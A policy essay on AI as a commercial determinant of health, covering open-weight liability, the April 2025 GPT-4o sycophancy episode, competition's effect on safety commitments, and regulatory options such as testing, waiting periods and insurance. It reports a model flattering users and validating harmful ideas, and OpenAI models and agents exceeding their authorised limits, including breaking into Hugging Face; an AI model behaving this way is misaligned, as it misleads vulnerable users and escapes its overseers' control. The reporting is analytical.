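Public health researchers have long studied such conflicts in other industries. They call the effects of business on health the commercial determinants of health. The World Health Organization's definition covers private-sector activities that affect health directly or indirectly, for better or worse (Jankhotkaew, Kosinska and colleagues, 2026, *Commercial determinants of health; accentuating positive, curtailing negative impacts*).

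In 2023, the medical journal The Lancet published a series on how businesses affect health. One of its papers, *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), attributes at least a third of the world's deaths to four industries: tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. The figure counts only harm and leaves out benefits, such as the fuel that ambulances run on. According to Medical Brief, the series also covers companies' political, financial, scientific and marketing practices, and how they manage their reputations.

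Several of these have close equivalents in AI. A model can improve a diagnosis or give dangerous advice. A free model is available both to clinics that couldn't otherwise afford one and to criminals. Companies lobby over release rules, as they did in July 2026, and pay for much of the research.

*Artificial intelligence as a new commercial determinant of health* (Bavli, Lexchin and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) applied the term to the whole industry. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses more on measurement. It separates personal exposure, such as talking to a chatbot, from ambient exposure, where AI shapes an institution's decisions about people. Someone who has never used AI, and so wouldn't appear in a count of chatbot users, could still have ambient exposure if, for example, a hospital's model helped decide who got an appointment.

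Researchers from four universities, including Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon, compared AI lobbying with that of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) reports that they found examples of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to act in companies' interests. They read 100 news articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and identified 27 patterns of influence, according to TUN's *Study*. News articles are a limited source for this because journalists report the lobbying they notice and rarely show whether a law would have been different without it.

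In *The Playbook*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, Snowdon (2025) rejects this kind of comparison altogether. He argues that the academic literature on harmful industries' political tactics offers no insight, and that public health campaigners use the tobacco playbook too. He is right that a shared tactic proves little. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Mozilla, which does not, signed the same letter in July. Whether a signatory sells chips does not settle whether the letter was correct.

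A company that pays for research can influence which questions get answered, even if the results are sound. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on health research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites the project's finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had taken money from a large technology company or worked for one.

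Unlike the tobacco companies, however, AI companies don't all want the same answer. A finding that open weights are dangerous would suit a company that sells closed models, while Nvidia would prefer the opposite. Each side therefore has a reason to look for faults in the other's evidence, but not to publicise a problem that they share.

AI differs from tobacco more in the product than in the politics. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, and doctors could count the deaths. A model may help a nurse and harm nobody, and the worst attack that people fear from published weights hasn't happened, so there are no deaths from it to count. Having fewer models might not improve public health the way having fewer cigarettes does.

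Food is a closer comparison, because people need it and the harm depends on the recipe and how much they eat. A manufacturer can make a snack so tasty that people eat too much of it, and a developer can make a chatbot so agreeable that some people rely on it too heavily. But while a food company can recall a bad batch, a developer can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

### What the developer of an open-weight model doesn't see

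A developer can't see how people use published weights on their own machines. If one of these users talks to the model every night instead of seeing a doctor, the developer won't find out, so it avoids the awkward position of knowing and doing nothing.

A developer may bear little legal responsibility for harm done with its open-weight model. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences offer no warranty and disclaim liability for damage. Injured people who never agreed to those terms could still sue, but they would have to show that the model contributed to their injury and that the developer should have prevented it. That would be difficult if someone else had removed the safeguards and run the model on a private machine that kept no records. Courts have had little opportunity to rule on such cases. If victims had one chance in ten of winning, the company in the example would expect to pay $2 million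 for a release with an expected harm of $1 billion.

Victims might do better to sue whoever runs the model. A company that builds a companion chatbot on Qwen sees the conversations and collects the subscription fees, so it has both the means and some reason to prevent harm. But it may be very small and go bankrupt before the case reaches court.

### What a closed developer gains from keeping people talking

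A closed developer can watch for harm and correct its model, but it also earns money from the users it monitors. This can go wrong, as it did when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how changes in training may have made a model more sycophantic. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

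Training can produce flattery that nobody intended if it gives approval too much weight relative to accuracy. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If accuracy counts for 90% of the total and approval for the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.86 to about 0.73. If accuracy counts for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.74.

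Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI went ahead with the launch, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

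Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an account from outside OpenAI, also describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. The episode shows that a model can please its users and be bad for them, and that OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts. It doesn't show that OpenAI intended to make people dependent on ChatGPT. Because the model was closed, OpenAI could fix the mistake for everyone within days.

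A closed developer's interest in long conversations depends on how it makes money. A subscriber who pays a fixed fee and chats all night costs the company more in computing than one who asks a question a week, but is probably less likely to cancel. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. Advertising would strengthen the incentive to keep users talking, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. *Advertising and large language models* raises another problem in medicine, where an advertiser's interest may differ from what a patient needs and the patient may mistake a sponsored answer for expert consensus.

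OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of distress. The last column applies those estimates to the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported in April 2025.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
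| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The groups overlap. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been ill anyway, and some may have found help sooner because of it. Researchers would need to follow similar people who did and didn't use the chatbot to separate these effects.

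OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and retrained the model. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies across the three areas tested, although they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the test and published the result, and outsiders can't examine the conversations.

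Nobody could produce such a table for an open-weight model running on thousands of private machines. Outsiders can test the model thoroughly for sycophancy, but they can't see how it affects its users. *Beyond social media* (Cali and van Kolfschooten, 2026) argues that governments should treat the chatbots adolescents use as public health technologies. For an open-weight chatbot, that would mean studying the adolescents directly, since no single company has the records.

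### Does competition weaken safeguards?

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly admitted the adjustment, judged that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

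The condition about overall risk is less strict than it sounds, because developers may each add little to that risk but together add a lot. An open-weight release could also make the exception permanent. A rival that relaxed the safeguards on a closed model could restore them, and OpenAI could then no longer justify using the exception, but nobody can withdraw published weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that it would otherwise pause. Anthropic reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

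Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons: its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and one high standard of protection against theft by states was "currently not possible" for any company. These difficulties are real, but they also make it easier for Anthropic to keep selling its models.

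Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors with such models have strong protections that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which Bostrom and others expect safety to suffer most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The July version of its policy still has the appendix on competitors.

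*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, shows that the change was smaller than it looked. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones, and the company hasn't weakened any existing protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive measures. Williams and Freund think honesty about this is better than a promise nobody would keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. So far, competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's promises about future models more than its safeguards on existing ones.

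A developer may hold back a model despite intense competition, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, Astra hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

But OpenAI may have given up less by waiting than it seems. A model that exceeds its instructions can damage the paying customer's own systems, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face that summer. Another incident would have angered customers and brought lawsuits and more government attention. Waiting therefore served both OpenAI's commercial interest and public safety. A better test of whether OpenAI would put safety first would be a model that is popular with its customers and endangers only other people.

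### What brings the interests closer together

The companies reply that they have good reasons to protect the public. OpenAI has promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than quick approval, and now treats a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch. Anthropic points out that its original policy encouraged rivals to copy it, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Competition can therefore raise standards too, at least while companies can afford to meet them. Developers of open-weight models answer that anyone can inspect their work, which a closed company can't offer.

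Concern for reputation quickly pushes a developer to fix a fault when users can see it, as they could with a chatbot that praised everything they wrote, but it is less effective when they can't. In 2026, OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise a danger that becomes clear only over time. Users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. The safeguard therefore probably drives away few customers, but customers are also unlikely to reward OpenAI for adding it, or to notice if a competitor leaves it out.

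Lawsuits are putting increasing pressure on closed developers. A court has brought together mental-health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding, and OpenAI expects the lawyers to file more. These cases are possible partly because chatbot conversations leave transcripts. Lawsuits would put less pressure on an open-weight developer, and less on any developer whose liability for a catastrophe exceeded its assets.

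Large customers can demand more of a developer than a court can. A hospital group can ask for test results before it signs a contract, and go elsewhere if they are poor. Anthropic has an agreement to make Claude available to more than 276,000 people at the accounting firm KPMG, so it has a lot to lose if the model leaks files or invents figures. But customers mainly ask about harm to themselves, and an accounting firm has no particular reason to check whether a model could help somebody else grow a virus.

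Pressure before a release can influence a developer more than the risk of punishment afterwards. In the invented example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy lowers the expected value of publishing the new model by only $20 million. If large customers threatened to cancel contracts worth $200 million in profit, the company would lose money by publishing and would keep the weights private.

The company needs pressure to publish the older model, because the clinics that would benefit from it aren't paying the company anything. A rival can create that pressure by publishing a similar model. The company would then lose most of the $100 million in sales whether or not it published its own, so it would have much less reason to hold the weights back.

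## Which rules could bring release decisions closer to the public interest?

A good rule would make developers less willing to publish dangerous models and more willing to publish useful ones. It would still work if developers abroad ignored it, and it would put little burden on small companies and researchers. No rule in force does all of this, and most proposals would do only part of it.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

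The EU's AI Act puts duties on any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

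The exemption is hard to qualify for. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) require developers to publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model for free. Developers may verify users for safety reasons, but can't require companies with many users to get a separate licence. Moonshot's special terms for large hosts would therefore probably disqualify Kimi K3. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 qualify. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters use one of these two licences, compared with 29% of American ones, so the licence condition excludes American developers more often.

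A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, meaning that it is at least as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, including to public health. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. This makes sense for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

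The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. A model that uses 55 billion parameters per token, as Amazon's Ergo does, would need 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. It would fall below the threshold however capable it was, although the Commission could still designate it individually. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's voluntary code of practice also doubted the threshold. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, they say they expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties.

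### What a duty means after release

A developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing the risk throughout the model's life. Once the weights are public, the developer can still warn hosts and report serious incidents, but it can't recall the model, so it has to do most of the work of assessing and reducing risk before release. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) agree that they should consider the software that others may foreseeably connect to a model and the computing power available to run it.

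They also promise to protect the weights from theft, which makes sense only until the weights are published. The code's text in *AI Act Documents* exempts any model weaker than one people can already download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from such a model, but one careless release then exempts every weaker model, whoever developed it.

People who alter a published model rarely take on the developer's duties, because the Commission's guideline applies those duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the 55-billion-parameter example, a third is 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, which might be plenty to remove its refusals, would take about 10²⁰ operations, or 1/22,000 of that threshold. The threshold spares hospitals and universities paperwork, but it also exempts the people most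 likely to make a model dangerous.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules, including foreign ones. A foreign developer can avoid fines if its terms clearly exclude distribution in the EU. A European firm that then builds a product on the model may count as the model's provider and inherit duties it can hardly fulfil, because it doesn't know how the model was trained. The threat of losing European customers should influence Alibaba, which sells cloud services, but would matter less to a developer that wants only attention.

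### The American review that left open models out

The US government has done nearly the opposite. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, officials told the companies that the review wouldn't cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* adds that the exemption applies "at least for now".

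Excluding open-weight models from the review gives developers a slight reason to publish weights, since they avoid a possible 30-day wait. It may also help American open models compete with Chinese ones, and The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* suggests this was the aim. But a test before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still correct it afterwards. The possibility that Chinese laboratories would refuse to take part did not justify leaving out Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

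Small developers have a different complaint, which is that they have to guess rules the large companies already know. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework. The rules were still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and nothing suggests that the White House had published them or added open models to the framework by early December.

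By then the administration was concentrating on a separate agreement, the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, so auditors could examine their open models before release. Amazon, which had published Ergo two days before the meeting, did not attend.

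### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts letting others copy and modify a model as deployment, so its reporting duties also cover published weights. Large developers must report critical safety incidents and describe how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. The law doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

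New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar after amendments. Illinois's SB 315 is newer. No court seems to have decided how any of the three laws applies to a model that someone other than its developer has altered. Disclosure can embarrass a careless developer, but it only weakly deters a foreign one with no office or customers in the state.

Congress may replace these laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft Great American AI Act would replace all three with federal rules. The draft's safety duties are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December its co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict than the bill.

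### Testing before release

Mandatory testing, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in July, would change a developer's incentives more than disclosure does. The invented company in the previous section wouldn't pay $50 million for a filter that reduced its own expected losses by only $10 million. But it would buy the filter if its model would otherwise fail the test, because failing would mean losing the $200 million it hoped to earn by publishing.

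Testers of an open-weight model would have to fine-tune it the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would also have to compare the result with models that people can already download. Otherwise, they might block a release that adds almost no risk.

Testing could entrench large firms. A $5 million test would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $5 million university project. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

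A high capability threshold addresses much of this concern, because hardly any university trains a model near the frontier. Governments can also pay for the tests. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre, and create a programme in which public and private laboratories evaluate models together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

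Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements by the developer's size. This would ease the burden on start-ups, but it is risky if a small company produces a very capable model. It would be better to decide whether to test a model based on its abilities, and use the developer's size to decide who pays for the testing.

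Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act addresses this objection by licensing competing verifiers that can update their methods, and by letting the government revoke a bad verifier's licence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, also wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Verifiers would need protection from commercial pressure, because a developer that chooses and pays its own examiner will prefer a lenient one.

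An American testing requirement can't stop someone in Ohio from downloading a model that Moonshot published in Beijing. A law could still forbid American cloud companies to host the model until it passes the test. This would affect most ordinary customers, because few can run such a large model themselves, but it would do little against a criminal who rents chips abroad. The government can also test a foreign open-weight model without the developer's help, as CAISI has done with GLM-5.2, and tell defenders what to expect. But defenders would learn this only after attackers could download the model.

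### Waiting a few months

A developer could give defenders access to a finished model and publish the weights later. Anthropic did the first part of this when it gave defenders access to Mythos Preview. A law could require this delay for any open-weight model above a danger threshold.

Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability on 1 January. With a lag of four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, the first open-weight model matches it on 1 May. A second open-weight developer, in another country, reaches the same level on 1 June. The table shows what a three-month wait would achieve.

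| | No waiting period | Both developers wait | Only the first developer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer publishes | 1 May | 1 August | 1 August |
| Second developer publishes | 1 June | 1 September | 1 June |
| Earliest date for downloading the ability | 1 May | 1 August | 1 June |
| Time for defenders since 1 January | 4 months | 7 months | 5 months |

Suppose a rule makes developers wait three months before releasing a model, but a second developer ignores it and releases an equally capable model after one month. Defenders then gain one month instead of three, and the first developer loses users to its competitor for the remaining two. Legislators could end the wait as soon as an equally capable model becomes available. This would be fairer to the first developer, but the length of the wait would then depend on how soon any competitor released such a model. If one did so after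 a day, defenders would gain almost no time.

Waiting also harms patients. Using the invented figures from the discussion of public health, a release that saves 1,000 lives a year would save 250 fewer if it came three months late. On average, the delay would save at least as many lives as it lost only if it removed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of an attack that kills five million people. Fewer patients would die because of the delay if hospitals could use a hosted copy in the meantime. The developer could charge for that copy, so it needn't lose much money. Meta published an open version of Muse Spark about six months after launching the closed one, and no law required it to wait.

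### Access for verified users

A developer could give verified users, such as a laboratory studying a dangerous virus, access to a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, while keeping the weights on its own servers. It can do this whatever its foreign competitors do, though there is little reason to control access to a model when people can download an equally good one.

Giving verified users the weights is much riskier than giving them hosted access. If 500 institutions each had a 0.5% yearly chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. With ten institutions, it would be about 5%. Hosted access can therefore serve many more people safely, while copies of the weights should go only to the few institutions that can't send their data elsewhere.

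Companies might also use verification to favor researchers who suit them. A scientist who finds an embarrassing fault could lose her access. A public health agency could check applicants instead, and the law could require developers to accept its decisions and explain any refusal. The agency would need enough staff to answer quickly, because a laboratory dealing with an outbreak can't wait three months for an account.

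### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits are a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. Compulsory insurance would help because the developer would have to pay for the risk in advance. In the invented example, full cover against the $1 trillion disaster would cost the company at least $1 billion. Publishing the weights would earn it only $200 million, so it would keep them private.

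Full insurance could also prevent good releases. If the expected harm were $300 million, publication would bring $200 million to the company and $500 million to everyone else, leaving a net public gain of $400 million. But the company would refuse to pay $300 million for insurance to earn $200 million, because it would be covering all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. A subsidy could correct this, though officials would have to estimate a benefit that nobody pays for.

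No insurer could cover $1 trillion, and nobody has a good way to price an attack that has never happened. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring plant owners to buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident up to a limit. A similar law could cover AI developers, with the government responsible for losses above the limit. Developers would then have less reason to prevent the largest disasters, so insurance would have to supplement testing rather than replace it.

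Developers of open models would object that they shouldn't pay for harm a stranger causes with an altered copy. If they had to, universities would probably stop publishing models. A fairer law would make a developer liable if it skipped reasonable tests or ignored a danger it had found, and would exempt models too weak to cause a catastrophe. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, points to existing product-liability law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Courts would still have to decide how that law applies to downloaded weights.

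An American court may be unable to make Moonshot pay damages, but it has jurisdiction over the American companies that host Moonshot's models. If those companies were partly liable, they would have a reason to demand test results from Chinese developers. Small hosts would suffer most, because they couldn't afford to check every model.

### Paying for open models

Public funding addresses the opposite failure, in which a company keeps a useful and fairly safe model private. In the invented example, publishing the older model would cost the company about $101 million, while the public as a whole would gain $250 million. If a government paid the company $110 million to release it, both the company and the public would benefit, leaving aside the cost of raising the taxes. A government could also train a model itself, as the Swiss universities did with Apertus.

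Governments that pay companies to publish their models may waste money on those that would have published anyway. Amazon, for example, had good commercial reasons to release Ergo and did so without a subsidy. Subsidising a frontier model could also help foreign rivals and criminals. Both problems are smaller if governments pay for what companies neglect, such as a small model that a clinic could run offline and that understands its patients' languages. Researchers and start-ups would benefit directly from such a model, even if foreign developers ignored the programme.

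### Weights in exchange for antitrust relief

The Manhattan Institute proposes letting the leading American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they publish open-weight models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The schedule matters because businesses can't plan around occasional releases. The institute admits that the models must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose the laboratories' secrets, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

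To beat the Chinese models, Anthropic would have to publish a model better than Claude Fable 5.1, its flagship from September, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as strong. Few companies would accept that in exchange for permission to share security information, particularly if they can get some of that permission without publishing such a model. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft would renew an existing law that gives antitrust protection for sharing vulnerabilities and incidents.

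A broad exemption might also let the largest laboratories coordinate on prices or agree to exclude smaller competitors. Congress could limit the exemption to named security topics and let regulators inspect the companies' exchanges. The release schedule is also a risk, because a laboratory with a deadline will want its evaluation to finish on time. Evaluators would need the power to postpone a release without the laboratory losing its exemption.

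If only one country adopts it, the trade has an advantage over a waiting period, because Chinese releases would defeat a waiting period but make the trade more useful. Start-ups would get more models to build on, but they would also face rivals allowed to work together.

### What one country can do alone

A country can adopt any of these measures without foreign agreement, but not all of them would do much good on their own.

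| Measure | If foreign developers ignore it | Main cost to small developers and researchers | Worth adopting alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Covers domestic releases and large hosts | Test fees, unless the state pays | Yes, with limited protection |
| Waiting period | Fails once a foreign equivalent appears | Later access to weights | Only while domestic open models lead |
| Verified access | Works until an equal model is downloadable | Paperwork and possible refusal | Yes |
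| Liability and insurance | Reaches domestic hosts | Premiums and legal advice | Yes, if it exempts weak models |
| Public funding | Still works | Little | Yes |
| Antitrust relief for scheduled releases | Still works | Stronger cooperation among large rivals | Yes |

Keeping a dangerous ability out of downloadable models for long would require an agreement between China and the United States. Each can stop its own companies from releasing models with that ability, but gains little by doing so while the other country's companies keep publishing them. The best open-weight models in December 2026 were Chinese, so an American waiting period would barely delay their release. France and other countries with capable developers would also need to join the agreement.

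Kupor argues that slowing American development wouldn't stop adversaries from advancing. This is a fair objection to a pause in training but a weaker one to a limit on publishing weights, since the United States and China could both keep building stronger models and selling access to them. China would give up more under such a limit, because its start-ups depend on open release to reach foreign customers. In return, it might want easier access to chips, but Congress is moving to restrict that access further.

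An agreement on publishing would be relatively easy to check, because a laboratory can't publish a model in secret the way it can train one, and either government could download the weights and test them. But a government would discover a violation too late to recall the model, so both would still need tests before release. Webster notes that Chinese rules on generative AI already cover stages from training data to the finished service, which gives officials a place to add a testing requirement. The two countries could begin with models that seriously help people make biological weapons, since an epidemic started with the help of either country's model could reach both.
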